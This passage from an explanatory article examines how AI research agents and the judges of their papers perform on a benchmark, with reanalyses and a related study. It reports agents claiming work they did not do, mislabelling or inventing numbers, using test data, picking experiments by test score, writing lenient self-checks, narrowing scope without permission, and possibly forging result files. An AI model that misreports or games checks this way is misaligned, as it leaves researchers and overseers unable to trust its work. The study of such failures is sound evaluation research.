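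Each check has its own rubric, and a paper passes only if it meets every condition. The agents could read every requirement before they started, so hidden requirements don't explain their failures.

Claude Opus 5 turned each scientist's proposal into a detailed task and draft rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. Some edits replaced vague wording, such as changing a requirement to beat older methods on the "vast majority" of five test functions to "at least four". Others prevented misunderstandings. In a task about lasers, the scientist explained that "seeds" meant the starting points for random numbers, not seed lasers.

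One of the 15 tasks builds on a 2018 paper about SNAP, a formula for simulating metals. A simulation needs the energy of each atom, which depends on where its neighbours are. SNAP turns those positions into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, using a recipe that people designed. The follow-up is to replace this recipe with one a program learns from data. After the scientist's edits, the main conditions were as follows.

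| Aspect | Minimum | Strong result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tantalum | Errors no larger than SNAP's | |
| Need for data | Results for 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the data, with ten random samples of each size | Matches SNAP's full-data accuracy with at most half the data on the harder groups of atomic arrangements |
| Other metals | A test on at least one of molybdenum, niobium and rhenium | Large data savings on all three |

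The draft had judged data savings mainly on one group of atomic arrangements. The scientist added liquids and surfaces, and required both methods to train on exactly the same data. A draft condition that named a setting in a particular simulation program became the physical requirement that an isolated atom has zero energy, which an agent could meet with different software.

In GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt at what is evidently this task, the agent's method beat SNAP on the fifth of the data held out from training, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. It also missed the data-saving target and did worse than SNAP on all three other metals. The agent acknowledged these failures, but it wrote the paper around them instead of trying to improve the method. Reporting such results accurately meets the integrity condition but not the sufficiency condition.

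### No paper passed all three checks

Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity check. One of the 21, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. None met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

| Agent | Papers that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Completeness and sufficiency conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
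| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Requiring a paper to meet every condition makes the results look worse than the percentages in the last two columns. Papers had about 18 integrity conditions on average. An agent that meets each one 97.8% of the time, independently, will meet all 18 in 67% of its papers. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 88.7%, the figure would be 12%. Its actual figure was 40%, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer papers than independent failures would have been.

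The researchers also report results with a pass mark of 90% of the conditions, which allows about one integrity failure per paper. This raises the number of papers that pass integrity from 21 to 31, but six of the nine agents still have no papers that pass, so the strict rule explains few of the integrity failures. It matters more for the other two checks, where the number of complete papers rises from 1 to 15 and the number that meet the scientist's bar rises from 0 to 12.

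Many papers also failed because the agent hadn't supplied adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. The judge recorded this problem in 128 papers and missed scientific targets in only 83. So although none met the scientist's bar, that doesn't mean all 135 experiments gave disappointing results.

### Work claimed but not done

Among the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults. More blatant cheating was less common. In 23 papers the agent used data during development that it should have kept for testing, and in two it typed in results and presented them as computed.

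Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the judge's reports in *Beyond fabrication* and gave some typical examples. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repeats when it had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never used. Running nine repeats instead of ten will rarely change a conclusion, whereas a missing term might invalidate the whole paper, but either fault is enough for a paper to fail the integrity check.

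Agents often missed such errors because their own checks were too weak. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two resolutions, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The model then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

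Claude Opus 4.8 said its paper was "verified end to end". More than 500 steps later, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features described in the text. Its searches for missing values and formatting errors couldn't have found the omission, because nothing in the table was malformed.

The researchers examined 64 runs in detail and found overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement but didn't go back to fix it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission. None of the 64 runs were by GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, two of the strongest agents, so these proportions may not apply to them.

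### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in a paper doesn't match the logs, the agent may have made it up or attached a real result to the wrong experiment. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand. They traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, six had no source in the agent's files, and 47 appeared there only as some other quantity. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

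One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but its files show that the baseline got that score. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

However, the study's control test gives reason to doubt the 81%. The researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, then searched the agents' files for them. They found 88% of these wrong values, because the files contain so many numbers. Most invented numbers would therefore appear in the files by chance, and a grader could easily classify them as misattributed.

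This may have happened in at least one case, where an agent reported that its method multiplied a certain cost by 1.57 and the only match in its files was a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent probably didn't get its number from that timing. Cases where a baseline's score appears beside the new method's name are much more convincing, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 47 are of this kind.

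They also built a program to trace numbers automatically. It looks for a matching value whose label in the files shares words with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted. But it accepted only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and people could trace most of the numbers it didn't accept. An accepted number therefore probably has the right source, but a person needs to check the rest.

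Across 99 papers, the program accepted an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% of every other agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are, arguing that the program works equally well on every agent's files. That can't be right, because a program that found only a third of each agent's traceable numbers could never accept 76% of any agent's numbers. OpenAI's agents may report more accurately, but they must also label their files in a way that makes the numbers easier for the program to find.

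GPT-6 Astra may also have had fewer chances to misreport a result. The four of its papers that the program could check had about 28 eligible numbers each, compared with about 236 in each of Claude Opus 5's.

### GPT-6 Astra as the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including its own 15, and gave its own the highest marks. It assessed every paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four assessments agreed that it was.

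The benchmark's researchers tested the judge in two ways. First, they measured its consistency on 52 papers. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four assessments for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers chose GPT-6 Astra for this reason, although they acknowledge that a judge can be consistently wrong. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual conditions, but a single changed mark can reverse a paper's overall grade.

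Second, they asked the original scientists to review three anonymous AI papers each and compared their criticisms with the judge's marks.

| What the scientists were asked | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to the original in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

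The perfect agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers compared only criticisms. The test shows whether the judge notices faults that experts notice, but not how often it fails a paper that an expert would pass. The papers also came only from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so no scientist in this test checked how GPT-6 Astra graded its own work.

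The best evidence on that question comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 5.5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, grade 30 of the papers for integrity with the same rubric. OpenAI's agents as a group again did best, failing 1.3% of the conditions, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for the open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. But 30 papers are too few to rule out a small bias in GPT-6 Astra's marks for itself.

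Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, passing 12 of the 30 papers compared with 6. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. The leniency was greatest for Anthropic's own agents, but the difference between companies wasn't statistically significant. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates on all 135 papers, Opus 5.5 would fail about 84 of them, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 114. This estimate is rough because the sample excluded papers with very large files and Opus 5.5 graded most of them only once. No human has settled the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate.

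Neither judge can affect the main result much by favouring its own company. If GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers too leniently, its true score is lower than 11 out of 15, and even with lenient grading none of its papers passed all three checks.

### What the paper alone conceals

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a grader gains from seeing the code and logs. They tested two older systems that write research papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on a task they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The systems had to find a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

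The first experiment tested how the systems chose datasets. Each system had to pick four from a randomly ordered list of 20. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Choosing at random, it would have picked those four once in 4,845 runs on average. The AI Scientist-v2 had a different bias. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't.

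To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A method developed without seeing the answers should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system seemed to have looked, but both sometimes tested on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper.

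The most serious flaw was how the systems chose which experiment to report. The researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment that had been best on all three now had the worst test result. This change should not have affected the choice, because researchers are supposed to keep the test data for a final check. But both systems tended to choose experiments with high test scores, even when their other scores were poor. As in the speedrun, picking the best of several noisy results makes a lucky result look like an improvement.

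None of these flaws needs to leave any trace in the finished paper.

| What the agent did | What a reader of the paper sees | What the code or logs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the easiest datasets | Good results on four datasets | The harder datasets it could have used |
| Tested on part of the data | An accuracy figure | The line of code that selected the part |
| Chose the experiment with the best test score | One strong result | The other experiments and their scores |

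Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. When the model saw only the paper, its verdicts were right 51% of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve if half the papers were flawed. When it also saw the logs and code, they were right 74% of the time. Its F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most flaws and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system has written.

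Earlier experiments had compared the two kinds of judgement for training models to do mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that models rewarded for correct steps and models rewarded only for correct answers got similar numbers of school problems right, but those rewarded only for answers more often used faulty reasoning to reach them. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that on harder problems, a model trained to grade each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

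### Objections to judging the process

Checking whether an experimental paper's results are true includes checking how the work was done, because the paper reports things that happened elsewhere. If it says "We averaged ten runs," even careful reading can't establish that there were ten runs. A proof contains its own evidence, so it can be checked without knowing how someone found it. A fast kernel can usually be judged the same way, but some kernels also needed their process checked because their speed came from exploiting the timer.

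A second objection is that nobody has time to read the logs. Kimi K3's runs had a median of 4,409 recorded steps. Software can do much of the checking. The judge in *Into the Unknown* needed about 28 minutes per paper, while an agent took 14 hours on average to produce one. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing program couldn't process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large or took too long to search. Saving everything can make an agent's work harder to audit than saving a few clearly labelled results.

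Logs can also mislead. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning its reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. The usual reply is that graders should rely on what the agent did, not on its explanations. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that every check had passed, the commands it had run showed how little those checks covered. But this approach works only if the records of the agent's actions are genuine. The agents in *Into the Unknown* produced the result files that the judge examined, so an agent could forge them. Records made by the scaffold, outside the agent's control, would be harder to fake.

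Process checks may also encourage an agent to put its effort into complete records instead of a better experiment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it checked its records after missing its scientific targets. Setting a separate standard for the science reduces this problem, because perfect records then can't make up for a method that doesn't work.

Honest, well-documented work can still be unimportant, which is the hardest objection to answer. A number that matches the logs may also come from a badly designed experiment. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two agents' runs, yet both papers deserved rejection. All 11 of GPT-6 Astra's papers that passed the integrity check fell short of what the scientists wanted.

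A rubric can include conditions about quality, but a judge may mark them too generously. Two conditions in the SNAP task required the agent to ground its method in earlier research and engage with that research in depth. For one paper, GPT-6 Astra marked both as met, citing comparisons with several established methods. The scientist who reviewed the paper agreed that it summarised earlier work, but complained that it didn't explain how that work had motivated the new method. Checking the logs couldn't settle this disagreement, because it was about the quality of an argument that both graders had read.
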